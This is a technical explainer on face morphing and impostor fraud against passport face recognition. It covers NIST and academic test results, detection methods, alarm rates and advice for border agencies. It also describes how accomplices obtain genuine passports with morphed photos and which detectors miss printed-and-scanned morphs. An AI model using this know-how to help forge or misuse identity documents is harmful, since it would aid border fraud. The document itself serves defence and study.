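A more accurate recogniser is not necessarily less vulnerable to morphed photos. It gives strangers lower scores, so the operator can reach the same false match rate with a lower threshold. It also tolerates more variation in age, lighting and pose, and that tolerance helps it match a person to a photo that is only partly theirs. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2022) calls the greater vulnerability of better recognisers the "morphing attack paradox".

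The geometry does not make the paradox inevitable. If a recogniser gave every honest holder a score of at least 0.9, even after ten years, the operator could set the threshold at 0.8 and refuse the midway morph without refusing any honest holder. However, operators who fix the false match rate first, as Frontex and the European Commission do, have no reason to set the threshold that high. They measure false matches with ordinary strangers, whom a much lower threshold would already refuse, and a higher one would only send more honest people to an officer.

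### One passport, two travellers

In *Updates on Face Morphing*, a November 2024 presentation to ICAO, Mei Ngan of NIST described how the fraud could work in the United States. The accomplice prints the morph on photo paper two inches square and mails it to the passport office with an application. Staff scan and examine the print. The applicant exists, is entitled to a passport and resembles the photo, so the office issues one. The accomplice then hands the passport to the person who wants to travel.

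Ngan and Grother call such a passport a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. It passes the signature check, and it also passes the search for stolen passports unless the accomplice reports it stolen. The accomplice and the traveller can take turns using it. If the traveller is caught, the accomplice can plausibly deny involvement, according to the University of Reading's *The Morphing Attack*.

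For this to work, the photo has to pass two checks. The first is by the official who handles the application, who has never met the applicant and may have only a small print to compare. People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, and Ferrara and Franco add that printing and scanning remove many of the small flaws that might have raised suspicion. The second check is by the face recognition system at the border, which must match the photo to someone the official never saw.

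The traveller gains the accomplice's nationality as well as a clean name, and so can travel without a visa wherever the accomplice could. The risk therefore extends well beyond the country that issued the passport. Ngan points out that a country that takes all its passport photos itself still has to process visitors whose governments let applicants supply their own.

### The "Magic Passport" and later tests

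In *The Magic Passport*, Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014) tested whether two people could share a passport. The paper's abstract is written as a fairy tale in which a wanted criminal sees an advertisement for cheap flights, realises that using his own passport would get him arrested, and calls a good friend.

The experiment was small, with ten people and two commercial recognisers, according to *On the Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Towards Morphed Face Attacks*, by Scherhag, Raghavendra and colleagues. For each pair of faces, the researchers used a recogniser's scores to choose from a range of possible blends. *An Overview of Recent Advances in Assessing and Mitigating the Face Morphing Attack*, a 2018 review by Makrushin and Wolf, reports that both recognisers accepted every attempt to pass with a morph. Their thresholds corresponded to a false match rate of 0.1%, the limit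 that Frontex recommends for gates.

Choosing the most promising blend is fair in a security test, since an attacker might do the same. But ten people are too few to show how often the method would work for others. Ferrara and colleagues later ran a larger test with 80 morphs and three products, and Makrushin and Wolf list the results:

| Commercial recogniser | Attempts with a morph accepted | Genuine attempts rejected |
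|---|---|---|
| First product | 99.4% | 1.1% |
| Second product | 70% | 38.4% |
| Third product | 33.1% | 77.4% |

The second product was the same version that had accepted every morph in 2014, so that result was partly due to the first study's small sample. The third product rejected the most morphs, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including more than three-quarters of the honest attempts (last column), so no border agency could use it. The first product was by far the best of the three at recognising faces, but it stopped almost no morphs. Results from three products of that period cannot establish a general rule, but they are consistent with Busch's paradox.

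Many passport offices still require photos to be printed and scanned, which might make morphs less effective. Scherhag, Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by printing 431 morphs on photo paper and scanning them on two machines. A commercial recogniser accepted all of the digital originals, 99.7% of the copies from one scanner and 97.3% of those from the other. The lowest score for any digital morph was 209 on the product's own scale, well above the acceptance threshold of 36.

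An open-source recogniser accepted 80.1% of the digital morphs and between 62% and 71% of the scanned ones. It was also a weaker system, which rejected 10.8% of genuine pairs in a separate set of photos. Both sets of figures probably overstate how often the morphs would be accepted at a gate, because the researchers compared each one with the original photos used to make it, while a gate takes a new photo, in different light and perhaps years later.

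### What counts as a successful morph

Early studies measured the share of attempts that were accepted, which can make morphs look more useful than they are. Suppose 100 accomplices each share a morphed photo with a different impostor, and all 200 people try to pass. If every accomplice passes and half of the impostors do, the recogniser accepts 75% of the attempts, although only 50% of the photos work for both people.

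Researchers therefore began to count morphs instead. The mated morph presentation match rate, or MMPMR, is the share of morphs that match both contributors, which is 50% in this example. A morph counts as a success if the lower of its two scores reaches the threshold. Arguably, this is still the wrong measure for a border, because the accomplice is entitled to use the passport and only the impostor's result matters. Makrushin and Wolf describe a separate measure that counts only the impostor's attempts.

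A gate may take several photos of the same traveller. Busch defines the MMPMR so that a morph succeeds if it matches at least one photo of each person. A stricter version requires it to match all of them. Busch's definition is closer to how gates work when they keep trying until a time limit runs out, so the stricter version can understate the danger at those gates.

Both versions also describe one recogniser at a time. Gates from different manufacturers use different recognisers, and an impostor may not know which one a gate uses or may have to pass several on one journey. In 2022, Busch and the three researchers behind the "Magic Passport" proposed a measure called Morphing Attack Potential, which the international standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 now recommends for testing how well recognisers resist morphs.

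Morphing Attack Potential is a grid of percentages. The figure in row *r* and column *c* is the share of morphs that match both people in at least *r* photos each, on at least *c* recognisers. In Busch's example, which uses five photos of each person and four recognisers, 85% of the morphs fool at least one recogniser with at least one photo of each person (the top left corner). In the bottom right corner, 28% fool all four recognisers with all five photos of each person. These morphs are the most dangerous because they would be likely to work almost anywhere.

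### Drawing the person in between

For a long time, morphs made by generative models were easier for a recogniser to reject than those made by averaging photos. *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, February 2026) changed that. It came from a University of Bologna group that includes all three researchers from the 2014 study.

Their method closely resembles the toy example. A recognition model turns each of the two photos into an embedding of 512 numbers. Software converts both embeddings into a form that a face generator can use and finds a point between them, and the generator draws a face for that point. Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues had considered something similar in 2019, but thought a face reconstructed from averaged embeddings would most likely fool only the recogniser that had produced them.

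It also fooled other recognisers. Di Domenico and colleagues tested their morphs on three commercial ones that rank among the best in NIST's tests, with thresholds set for a false match rate of 0.1%. The table shows the share of morphs that matched both people. One set of morphs came from photos of 200 real people and the other from computer-generated portraits of 254 fictitious people.

| Morphs | At least one recogniser | At least two | All three |
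|---|---|---|---|
| Real people, Arc2Morph | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Real people, seven older methods | 97.3–99.7% | 89.9–98.9% | 70.2–95.9% |
| Invented people, Arc2Morph | 97.6% | 86.5% | 63.6% |
| Invented people, six older methods | 89.3–94.2% | 78.3–86.7% | 55.8–74.0% |

On real faces, Arc2Morph improves only slightly on the best older method, which already fooled all three recognisers at once with 95.9% of its morphs. On invented faces, three older methods fooled all three at once more often than Arc2Morph did. Di Domenico and colleagues suggest that photos of the same invented person vary more than photos of the same real person, which makes every morph harder to match.

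Another test used ten photos of each invented person, meant to look like pictures taken at a gate. For 99.9% of the morphs, at least one photo of each person fooled all three recognisers, and for 84.3%, all ten did. These figures deserve less weight than the others because the same generator produced both the morphs and the gate photos. Di Domenico and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the high rates.

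Their tests with photos from gates are more convincing. One set had 612 photos of 60 people, taken at working gates, including some at Lisbon and Athens airports. Another had 1,500 gate images of 150 people, from a test collection for morphs that Raja, Ferrara and colleagues (2020) built in a European project and described in *Morphing Attack Detection*. Commercial software had picked out pairs of people who looked alike, as real accomplices might. Against six recognisers, Arc2Morph outperformed the older methods and three other generative ones.

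The method used to find the point in between made only a modest difference. Di Domenico and colleagues tried four methods, and a summary score for Morphing Attack Potential (maximum 1) ranged from 0.97 to 0.98 on the real faces and from 0.82 to 0.89 on the invented ones. Defenders therefore can't expect the attack to fail because the attacker chose the wrong method.

These figures cover only face recognition systems. The study did not show the morphs to passport officials, so it does not establish how many they would have accepted for passports.

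### Seven years of better recognisers

NIST has tested many more recognisers than any of these studies. Ngan told ICAO in 2024 that every modern algorithm NIST had tested was vulnerable to morphs, and that parts of the US government had tested systems already in use and found them vulnerable too.

The public results are on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, last updated in January 2026. A graph there plots each recogniser's MMPMR against its false non-match rate on ordinary photos, so readers can see whether more accurate recognisers also resist morphs better. It includes ordinary recognisers and some designed to resist morphs. NIST sets every threshold for a false match rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit Frontex recommends. At Frontex's limit, the same recogniser would accept at least as many morphs and probably more.

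At a European workshop in May 2026, Ngan presented results for face recognisers from five leading developers. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, their false non-match rates had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all, and the best recognisers were still highly susceptible.

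Busch argued for his paradox in 2022, citing earlier NIST results that accurate recognisers are more vulnerable to morphs than inaccurate ones. The newer comparison supports the weaker claim that years of progress on ordinary photos brought hardly any progress on morphs. A border agency therefore has little reason to expect the next software update to fix the problem.

Ngan sees a possible solution in work on telling twins apart. NIST hopes that if developers concentrate on this, the morphing problem may disappear as a side effect. A recogniser that could distinguish twins would have to reject a face that differs from the right one only in small details, and a morph of two unrelated people usually differs by more than that. But ten years of ageing can also change a face by more than the difference between two twins, so the recogniser would have to learn which differences come with age and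 which indicate a different person.

### Known cases and the missing total

The first known case predates the research, according to *Facial Morphing* (2019), an industry white paper. In 2013, the German Federal Police caught someone with a British passport on which a morph covered the original printed photo. This fraud was cruder because it involved tampering with a finished document. The morph could deceive an officer looking at the page, but it would not help at a gate because covering the printed photo does not change the one on the chip.

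Activists were behind the first well-publicised case of a government issuing a passport with a morphed photo. Busch recounts that in September 2018 a German group blended a photo of one of its members with one of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, and received an authentic German passport. The group revealed this itself. The case shows that a passport office was fooled at least once, but it doesn't show how often others were doing the same or whether Mogherini could have travelled on the passport.

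Police in Slovenia found people morphing passport photos for money. In September 2021, they reported that airport police in Ljubljana had detected more than 40 morphing cases in the previous 12 months. In Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*, Busch describes a professional service that sold Albanian citizens an itinerary to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw, along with a Slovenian passport whose photo combined their face with that of its Slovenian owner. More than 40 cases at one airport in a year suggest an organised trade, though the figure excludes undetected cases.

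According to the same article, which is based largely on an interview with Busch, border inspectors around Europe had found more than 1,000 passports with morphed photos, the largest published count. The article does not say who counted the cases, which countries they came from or what period they cover. It also does not say whether an inspector's suspicion was enough for a case to be counted, or whether proof was needed, such as a confession or the original photos. Busch mentions a second route, in which people leaving Mali buy a passport with a photo that morphs their face with that of a European citizen of about the same age and skin colour.

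None of these numbers estimates how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother describe the prevalence as "unknown and difficult to quantify" without technical means of detection, and note that ordinary border and immigration work uncovered the known cases. That work is most likely to catch careless travellers and people on routes the police already suspect.

The possible totals therefore cover a wide range. The 40 detected cases would imply about 80 morphs in all if the Ljubljana police caught half of those that passed through their airport, and about 4,000 if they caught one in a hundred. The published count fits both equally well. A rise in reported cases would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean more fraud or only more inspectors who know what to look for.

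The number of morphs already in circulation will remain a guess until someone checks a random sample of passports, including those of travellers who aroused no suspicion, against photos known to show only the rightful holder. Software could help sort the photos, but if morphs are rare, even a low false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real detections, and investigators would have to follow up each one.

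## Detecting morphed photos with software

Face recognisers have improved for years but have become little better at resisting morphs, so researchers have built separate software to detect them. A morph detector scores how much a photo looks like a morph and flags the photo if the score reaches a threshold. Single-image detectors (S-MAD, for single-image morphing attack detection) examine only the suspect photo. Differential detectors (D-MAD) compare it with a trusted photo, one known to show only the person who presents the document. A passport office that receives a first application by post has only the submitted photo, so it needs S-MAD, while a gate photographs every traveller and can use D-MAD.

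### Misses and false alarms

The morphing attack classification error rate, or MACER, is the share of morphs that a detector passes as genuine. The bona fide sample classification error rate, or BSCER, is the share of genuine photos that it flags as morphs. A detector that misses 28 of 100 morphs and flags 10 of 1,000 genuine photos has a MACER of 28% and a BSCER of 1%. Raising the threshold lowers the BSCER and raises the MACER.

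Older studies use APCER for the miss rate and BPCER for the false-alarm rate. These names come from the standard on masks and other fakes shown to a camera. NIST switched from BPCER to BSCER in June 2025 to match the new international standard on morphing, but some recent papers, such as *FD-MAD* (2026), still use the old names.

Many papers also give the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where MACER and BSCER are the same. It is convenient for comparing detectors, but few gates could run at that threshold. With an equal error rate of 5%, a gate would stop one honest traveller in 20. Papers also differ in which error they fix. NIST fixes the BSCER and reports the MACER, while *Face Re-morphing* (2026) fixes the MACER at 1% and reports the BSCER. A result "at 1%" can therefore refer to either missed morphs or false alarms.

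### Traces of blending in one photo

Averaging leaves double edges in a morph. A morph may also have patches of skin with different textures, and morphs from image generators can have regular patterns in their finest detail. An S-MAD detector crops the face, measures its texture and fine detail, and passes the measurements to a classifier trained on labelled morphs and genuine photos. In many newer detectors, a neural network learns what to measure.

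NIST opened its tests of morph detectors in 2018. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that, by March 2020, S-MAD detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a BSCER of 1%. The one exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs in one set, but those morphs were made with a method developed at the same university.

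That exception points to the main weakness of S-MAD. A classifier learns whatever separates the two groups in its training photos. If all its training morphs came from one program, it can separate them by that program's quirks, which morphs from another program may not have. Ngan and Grother found in 2025 that S-MAD worked on morphs from programs represented in its training data, but was often very inaccurate on other kinds. An attacker can choose the program and retouch the result by hand, so accuracy on unfamiliar morphs matters most. NIST keeps some of its test morphs secret for this reason, and it recently added two kinds made with diffusion models, a newer type of image generator.

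Researchers at the University of Ljubljana have tried to avoid the problem by training a detector, SelfMAD, without any morphs. It learns from photos with software-added flaws of the kinds that blending leaves. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, this improved its results on unfamiliar and high-quality morphs. Marić, Ivanovska and Štruc (2026) instead tried general-purpose AI models that accept both images and text, in *Exploring Multimodal Large Language Models for Morphing Attack Detection*. According to Biometric Update's *New research shows MLLMs can boost biometric morph attack detection*, these models outperformed widely used S-MAD detectors and may also be able to explain their decisions to an official.

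In a July 2020 update, Ngan and colleagues reported that at a fixed threshold, sharper photos caused fewer false alarms but more missed morphs. An office that sets its threshold using old, low-resolution photos and then starts to accept sharper ones could therefore miss more morphs without noticing.

Marriott (2025), in *Robustness of Morphing Attack Detection to Compression*, found that light compression did not help morphs escape detection, but heavy compression caused more false alarms. Marriott recommends at least 20 kilobytes for a face crop 216 pixels square. Some documents store the face image in a QR code, which has room for only about one kilobyte, too little for morph detection to work properly.

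### What a printer and a scanner do to the evidence

In *Printed and Scanned* (October 2026), Paulo, Proença and Neves measured how printing and scanning affect S-MAD. They took a standard test collection of 204 genuine photos and 5,483 morphs from six morphing methods, printed every image on glossy photo paper, and scanned the prints at 300 and 600 dots per inch. They ran eight detectors, all trained only on digital images, on the original files and on the scans. The table gives the detectors' equal error rates, averaged over the six methods.

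| Detector | Digital file | Scan at 600 dpi | Scan at 300 dpi |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++ | 1.06% | 7.27% | 8.41% |
| FD-MAD | 5.10% | 77.51% | 75.58% |
| OrthoMAD | 8.70% | 32.78% | 30.38% |
| Inception-MAD | 9.66% | 31.25% | 33.99% |
| MADation, smaller version | 11.89% | 53.56% | 56.16% |
| MADation, larger version | 11.95% | 35.59% | 34.45% |
| MixFaceNet-MAD | 12.83% | 36.83% | 31.21% |
| PCA-MAD | 26.82% | 60.03% | 63.60% |
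| **Average** | **11.00%** | **41.85%** | **41.72%** |

Guessing at random would give an equal error rate of 50%. A higher rate means the detector tended to score genuine photos as more suspicious than morphs. FD-MAD, which the same three researchers had built, fell from second best to worst. It looks for irregularities in an image's fine detail, where printing adds a pattern of ink dots and scanning adds smoothing.

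Scanning at a higher resolution made almost no difference, and a second scanner gave averages of about 39% and 40%. The morphing method mattered much more. Averaged over the eight detectors, the equal error rate rose from 0.70% to 25.90% at 600 dpi for morphs from one older averaging program, and from 5.78% to 60.73% for morphs from a diffusion model.

The morphs still fooled face recognisers. With the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace matched 92.3% of the diffusion morphs to both people before printing and 96.1% after printing and scanning at 600 dpi. Paulo and colleagues suggest that printing removes the fine flaws that detectors need but keeps the broader facial structure that recognisers use.

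Morph detectors can fail in either direction on scanned photos, by flagging genuine ones or by missing morphs. In NIST's 2020 test, most detectors flagged nearly every scanned photo, genuine or not. The Bologna detector instead began to miss morphs that it had caught as digital files. An office that scans printed photos would have to test each product on those scans to know which error it tends to make.

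Paulo and colleagues used only one printer and deliberately did not train the detectors on scanned photos. They expect training on real or simulated scans to recover some of the lost accuracy. Encouragingly, SelfMAD++, a successor to SelfMAD, held up best without such training. Even so, its equal error rate of 7% would produce too many false alarms for a busy office.

### Comparing the photo with a live face

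A D-MAD detector can ignore ink dots and skin texture because it has a second photo to compare. *V-MAD* (Borghi, Franco and colleagues, 2024) describes a leading version, in which a recogniser turns the passport photo and the live photo into embeddings, and a classifier trained on many such pairs decides whether the passport photo is a morph.

The gate's ordinary face comparison reduces the same embeddings to one score, which cannot separate a morph from an old photo. A classifier receives all the numbers in the embeddings, so it can in principle learn to distinguish changes caused by ageing from those caused by a second person's face.

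D-MAD depends less than S-MAD on which program made the morph. In 2020, one D-MAD detector missed at most 16% of the morphs in each of NIST's six data sets, but only at a BSCER of 10%. At 1%, every D-MAD detector missed a very high share. By May 2026, a leading D-MAD detector could catch about 72% of morphs at a BSCER of 1%, according to Biometric Update's report of Ngan's talk, which is a large improvement. In the same talk, Ngan described unfamiliar morphs as a continuing problem for S-MAD, so a passport office with no second photo to compare has gained much less since 2020.

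The detection rate also depends on which morphs are in the test. The German security company secunet reports that its D-MAD product caught 82% of NIST's hand-made, high-quality morphs at a BSCER of about 1%, and 94% at about 4%. NIST's public summary table, last updated in January 2026, uses a stricter BSCER limit of 0.3%. A stricter limit cannot raise the detection rate, so the detector that caught 72% at 1% would catch at most 72% at 0.3%, and probably less.

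Printing seems to reduce accuracy less here. BioLab's *Result of algorithm MagFace 1 on DMAD-SOTAMD_P&S-1.0* reports an equal error rate of 4.83% for one D-MAD detector on the University of Bologna's benchmark of printed and scanned morphs. Paulo and colleagues used a different collection, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

D-MAD can still fail on a particular kind of morph. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (November 2026) describes a general-purpose multimodal model that compared pairs of photos. The model caught all 80 morphs made by two methods but missed 23 of the 40 made by the older method of averaging facial landmarks. Forty morphs of each type are too few to give precise rates.

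A more basic difficulty is that identity-based detectors become less accurate when the accomplice, rather than the impostor, presents the document, as *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2024) shows. The photo usually looks more like the accomplice, so it contains less of the impostor's face to detect. Passport offices face this case, and it recurs whenever the accomplice uses the passport for an ordinary trip.

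### Recovering the second face

Demorphing is a form of D-MAD that tries to subtract the person at the camera from the passport photo and see who is left. In a toy example with two-number embeddings, person A is at (1, 0), person B is at (0, 1), and an equal morph of the two is at (0.5, 0.5). Doubling the morph and subtracting A's live photo gives (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is B. If the passport photo shows only A, at (1, 0), the same calculation gives (2, 0) − (1, 0) = (1, 0), which is A again.

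The software then compares the result of the subtraction with the live photo. The similarity is 0 for the morph and 1 for the unmorphed photo. A direct comparison would have given 0.71 and 1, so the subtraction widens the gap between them.

The first demorphing method reversed the stretching and averaging directly on the photos. It assumes that the morph was a simple average and that the software found the facial landmarks accurately, but real photos do not fit these assumptions neatly. *SFDemorpher* (Ismayilov and Spreeuwers, 2026) uses trained neural networks instead. It encodes the passport photo and the live photo in the internal format of a face generator, combines them into a description of the possible second person, and has the generator draw that face. A face recogniser then compares the drawing with the live photo. A high score means that no second person emerged and the passport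 is probably genuine, while a low score indicates a morph.

Some earlier systems were trained only on morphs, so they removed part of the traveller's identity even from genuine photos. SFDemorpher's training alternated between morphs and genuine passport photos. About 80% of its training material showed computer-generated people, which reduces the need for real people's biometric data.

Ismayilov and Spreeuwers tested it with 13 morphing methods, 12 of which were absent from its training data. One set of morphs, made from photos of 200 people, let them test the impostor and the accomplice separately. The table shows the equal error rates.

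| Method | Impostor at a gate | Accomplice at a passport office |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, an ordinary recogniser | 0.20% | 11.88% |
| ACIdA, a D-MAD detector designed for both cases | 2.25% | 10.50% |
| First demorphing method | 0.25% | 13.56% |
| SFDemorpher | 0.25% | 5.33% |

In the gate column, the ordinary recogniser did as well as any other method. Its testers could choose the threshold that best separated morphs from genuine photos, and the genuine pairs differed in expression and lighting rather than by years of ageing. An airport gate has to admit people with nine-year-old photos, so it cannot use that threshold, and these very low rates do not carry over.

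The passport office column is more useful. A skilled forger blends only the inner face and keeps the accomplice's own hair, ears and outline, so the photo contains nothing of the impostor's outer face to recover. SFDemorpher halved the error rate of the other methods, but when set to miss only 1% of morphs, it still wrongly flagged 21% of genuine photos. Simulating printing and scanning raised the equal error rate from 5.33% to 6.73%. Changing the recogniser from AdaFace to ArcFace had a larger effect, raising the rate to 12.3%.

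An office needs a trusted photo of the applicant to do any of this. If it takes one for this purpose, it could put that photo in the passport, so the method makes most sense for renewals, where the office already has a photo on file.

A demorphing system also gives investigators an image of the second person's face. On average, SFDemorpher's reconstruction was close enough to that person's real photo for AdaFace to match them. NIST now has a separate test of how well software recovers the original faces from a morph. *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the harder task of demorphing without a trusted photo.

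### Several frames from the gate

Detectors perform much worse on photos from working gates than on laboratory photos. Borghi and colleagues collected the 612 gate photos later used to test Arc2Morph, and compared them with genuine document photos and with 1,142 morphs. Using one frame at a time, the first demorphing method had an equal error rate of 15.0%, and two other D-MAD detectors had 22.1% and 39.2%. To miss only 1% of morphs, the demorphing method would have had to flag half of the genuine photos. This test was harder than the one in the gate column above because it mixed impostors with accomplices, but poor light and tilted heads probably also explain some of the difference.

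Video-based detection (V-MAD) uses the short sequence of frames that gates usually record. The software runs a D-MAD detector on every frame and combines the scores. A higher score is more suspicious. Suppose three frames of a traveller with a morphed passport score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the last frame is blurred. The average is 0.6 and the median is 0.7. If a separate program rates the frames' quality and weights them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.75.

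Borghi and colleagues found that using the sequence of frames made detection more accurate and robust. Combining frames mainly removes errors caused by things that change from one frame to the next, such as a blink or a shadow. It helps little with an old passport photo, which lowers the match with every frame.

Di Domenico, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Frame You Take* on a competition on this approach that attracted 24 valid entries. Di Domenico told a European workshop in May that the results were promising but that the field needed larger data sets.

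### Searching past applicants

Many passport offices already run a 1:N search on each new photo to find people applying under two names. Ngan and Grother point out that the same search can turn up morphs without the office buying a dedicated detector.

When an honest applicant renews a passport, a search of the photo database should rank the applicant's own earlier photos first, with very high scores. A morph produces scores that are high but lower than usual. If both contributors are in the database, photos of two different people may appear near the top. For a first application, the search should find nobody, so a fairly strong match with an existing passport holder is suspicious.

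Finding two people near the top of the list is stronger evidence of a morph than a low score for the applicant's own photos. Ageing can lower that score, but it does not explain a strong match with a stranger, although a twin or other close relative might. Ngan said in May 2026 that early results for renewals looked promising. The method depends heavily on the recogniser, and the office has to use its own data to determine which scores are unusual. If the impostor is a foreigner who has never applied for that country's passport, only the accomplice's photos will appear, and the only evidence staff have will be a slightly low score.

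### One real alarm in 140

How useful an alarm is depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows. Suppose a set of gates handles a million crossings, 100 of them with morphed passports, and uses a detector that catches 72% of morphs at a BSCER of 1%.

| | Morphed passports | Genuine passports |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The detector raises 10,071 alarms, of which 72, or about one in 140, are for actual morphs. If checking each alarm takes ten minutes, officers will spend almost 1,700 hours on them, or about 23 hours for every morph, assuming they recognise each morph when they examine it.

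An alarm still raises the chance that a passport contains a morph well above the initial one in 10,000. But for half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 14,000 genuine passports.

If *p* is the share of crossings with morphs, *d* the share of morphs caught and *f* the BSCER, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). One alarm in 15 would be real with 1,000 morphs per million crossings, and about one in 1,400 with 10. NIST's stricter limit of 0.3% would cut the false alarms to about 3,000, but even if a detector caught all 100 morphs at that setting, only one alarm in 31 would be real.

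The European research project iMARS set its D-MAD detectors a target of catching at least 90% of morphs while flagging no more than 6% of genuine photos. The detectors met this target on every benchmark, according to Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform image quality research results encouraging*. At passport gates, a detector that only just met the target would raise about 60,000 false alarms per million crossings.

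Ngan suggests running detectors "behind the scenes" for now and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. Nobody would wait longer at the gate, and the agency would begin to learn how many morphs it receives. However, an impostor would already have entered the country before anyone investigated.

### Setting the threshold

Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the threshold according to the risk they face and the number of alarms they can investigate, and they work through three situations.

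A passport office that believes morphs are rare might set a high threshold, based on how many flagged photos its reviewers can examine in a day. If the office receives 20,000 applications a day and reviewers can handle 60 flags, the BSCER can be at most 0.3%. The office then looks up how many morphs the detector would miss at that setting and decides whether that number is acceptable. External tests give a starting point, but the office has to adjust the threshold using its own photos.

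At a gate, morph detection adds to the refusals already caused by face comparison. If each check wrongly stops 1% of honest travellers, together they could stop almost 2%. Ngan and Grother suggest that an operator might loosen the face comparison slightly to compensate, but acknowledge that this may admit more impostors. The operator would then give up some protection against stolen passports to gain protection against morphed ones, probably without knowing which are more common.

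Their other suggestion for gates, which costs less, is to skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants in person, since those passports are unlikely to contain morphs. The gate would need to take the date of issue into account, because passports issued before a country changed its rules may remain valid for up to ten years.

Ngan and Grother consider a low threshold reasonable for people who enrol remotely with their own phones. The software then flags more people, including more honest applicants, and everyone it flags has to enrol in person, so this works only where offices are within reach.

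### Investigating a flagged photo

Ngan and Grother advise staff to look first for visible flaws when S-MAD flags an application photo. If the photo arrived as a digital file, staff should also check the data stored with it, which may include the date, the place and the name of the editing program. A forger might leave the name of a morphing tool there, though a careful one would remove it.

For a renewal, staff can retrieve every earlier photo under the applicant's name, compare each with the new photo using D-MAD and ordinary face recognition, and search the whole database for other matches. If the results suggest a morph, the office should refuse the application, keep the documents as possible evidence of fraud, and ask for a new photo taken under trusted conditions.

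After a D-MAD alarm at the border, an officer should take the traveller aside and compare the scars, moles and ear shape in the passport photo with those in the live one. None of these is conclusive, since a scar may be newer than the photo and make-up can hide a mole. The officer then takes a new, high-quality photo and repeats the software checks with it.

The two photos taken that day should match each other best. The passport photo should match the new, better photo less well, and the original gate photo least well. The score between the passport photo and the new photo matters most, because poor lighting can't explain a low result. A low score would be suspicious for a passport issued last year but unremarkable for one about to expire, so this test is weakest on old passports.

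Some passports also hold fingerprints or iris images, which are much harder to manipulate because officials often collect them in person. Ngan and Grother recommend checking the traveller against them where they exist. An impostor who resembles the passport photo would still have different fingerprints from those stored in the passport.

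## Masks, screens and look-alikes at the camera

An impostor who looks enough like a passport's holder can use the genuine passport without altering its photo. The signature on the chip is valid and there is no morph to detect, so only the face comparison can expose the fraud. That comparison is less likely to catch the impostor, who chose the passport because its holder looks similar.

### Somebody else's genuine passport

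In 2022, European authorities caught 19,341 people using or carrying a total of 26,249 fraudulent documents at the EU's external borders and on journeys between European countries, according to Frontex's *Risk Analysis for 2023/2024* (2023). Impersonation made up 15% of the detected fraud, compared with 64% for counterfeits. If the 15% is a share of documents, it represents roughly 3,900 of them. Impersonation featured in almost a quarter of the cases among people leaving the EU, whose main destination was the UK, and among people travelling within it.

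Frontex's *An integrated approach to combat document and identity fraud* (2024) reports 17,424 people and 22,395 fraudulent documents for 2023. That count covers only the external borders, so the lower figures do not show that fraud fell.

Both years' figures include only people who were caught. They probably understate impersonation more than forgery, because a counterfeit carries physical evidence that a document reader or an officer can find, while a genuine passport used by the wrong person doesn't. The figures also don't separate people caught at eGates from those caught at officers' desks. Frontex's *Annual Risk Analysis 2025* (2025) lists impostors among the persistent tactics at EU airports but gives no number for them.

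The Entry/Exit System has made one version of this fraud riskier. It stores visitors' faces and fingerprints, so a person who returns under another name can match their own earlier record. Krone's *New System* reports that Belgian authorities recorded 108 matches in three months, 61% of which linked the same biometric data to different names. In February 2026, a check exposed a man who had already tried to enter three times under other identities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU digital border system flags security risks with 150 million crossings tracked*.

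The system can't recognise people on their first visit, and it doesn't register EU citizens, so an impostor with a genuine EU passport bypasses it. Frontex expects smuggling networks to respond to the new system partly by sending impostors with genuine documents, according to VisasNews' *Fake documents, visa misuse and tighter checks*.

### Relatives, twins and people of the same age and sex

A recogniser tends to give more similar embeddings to people of the same sex, similar age and similar ancestry, because their faces share many of the features it measures. A false match rate averaged over all pairs of travellers therefore understates the rate among similar people. Suppose one random pair in 20 is alike in all three respects, and these pairs produce every false match. An overall rate of 0.1% then means a rate of 2% among similar pairs. If the chances were independent, an impostor with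 100 passports belonging to people like him in these respects would have an 87% chance that at least one matched, compared with 63% for 1,000 passports picked at random.

Siblings look even more alike, and identical twins can defeat the best recognisers. *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems* (Busch, 2025) shows a NIST comparison of a photo of Mei Ngan with one of her twin sister. Recognisers from two leading developers, Idemia and Paravision, declared a match, with scores that fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would reach. A gate set to a false match rate of 0.1% accepts one in 1,000 such comparisons, about 2,000 times as many, so no threshold that a gate could realistically use would have separated the sisters.

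One pair of twins is too few to estimate an error rate, so NIST set up a separate test to measure it, which Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*. Identical twins are not especially rare. Busch puts twins at 3% of newborns in the United States and identical twins at a quarter of those, or about one newborn in 133.

Face recognisers have become better at matching photos of the same person taken years apart, but tolerating that much change makes it harder to tell twins apart. In a recent talk, Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two recognisers from 2014 failed to match them, and one gave a score so low that 48% of comparisons between different people would have reached it. Recognisers from 2024 and 2025 matched the photos as confidently as the other two had matched the twins.

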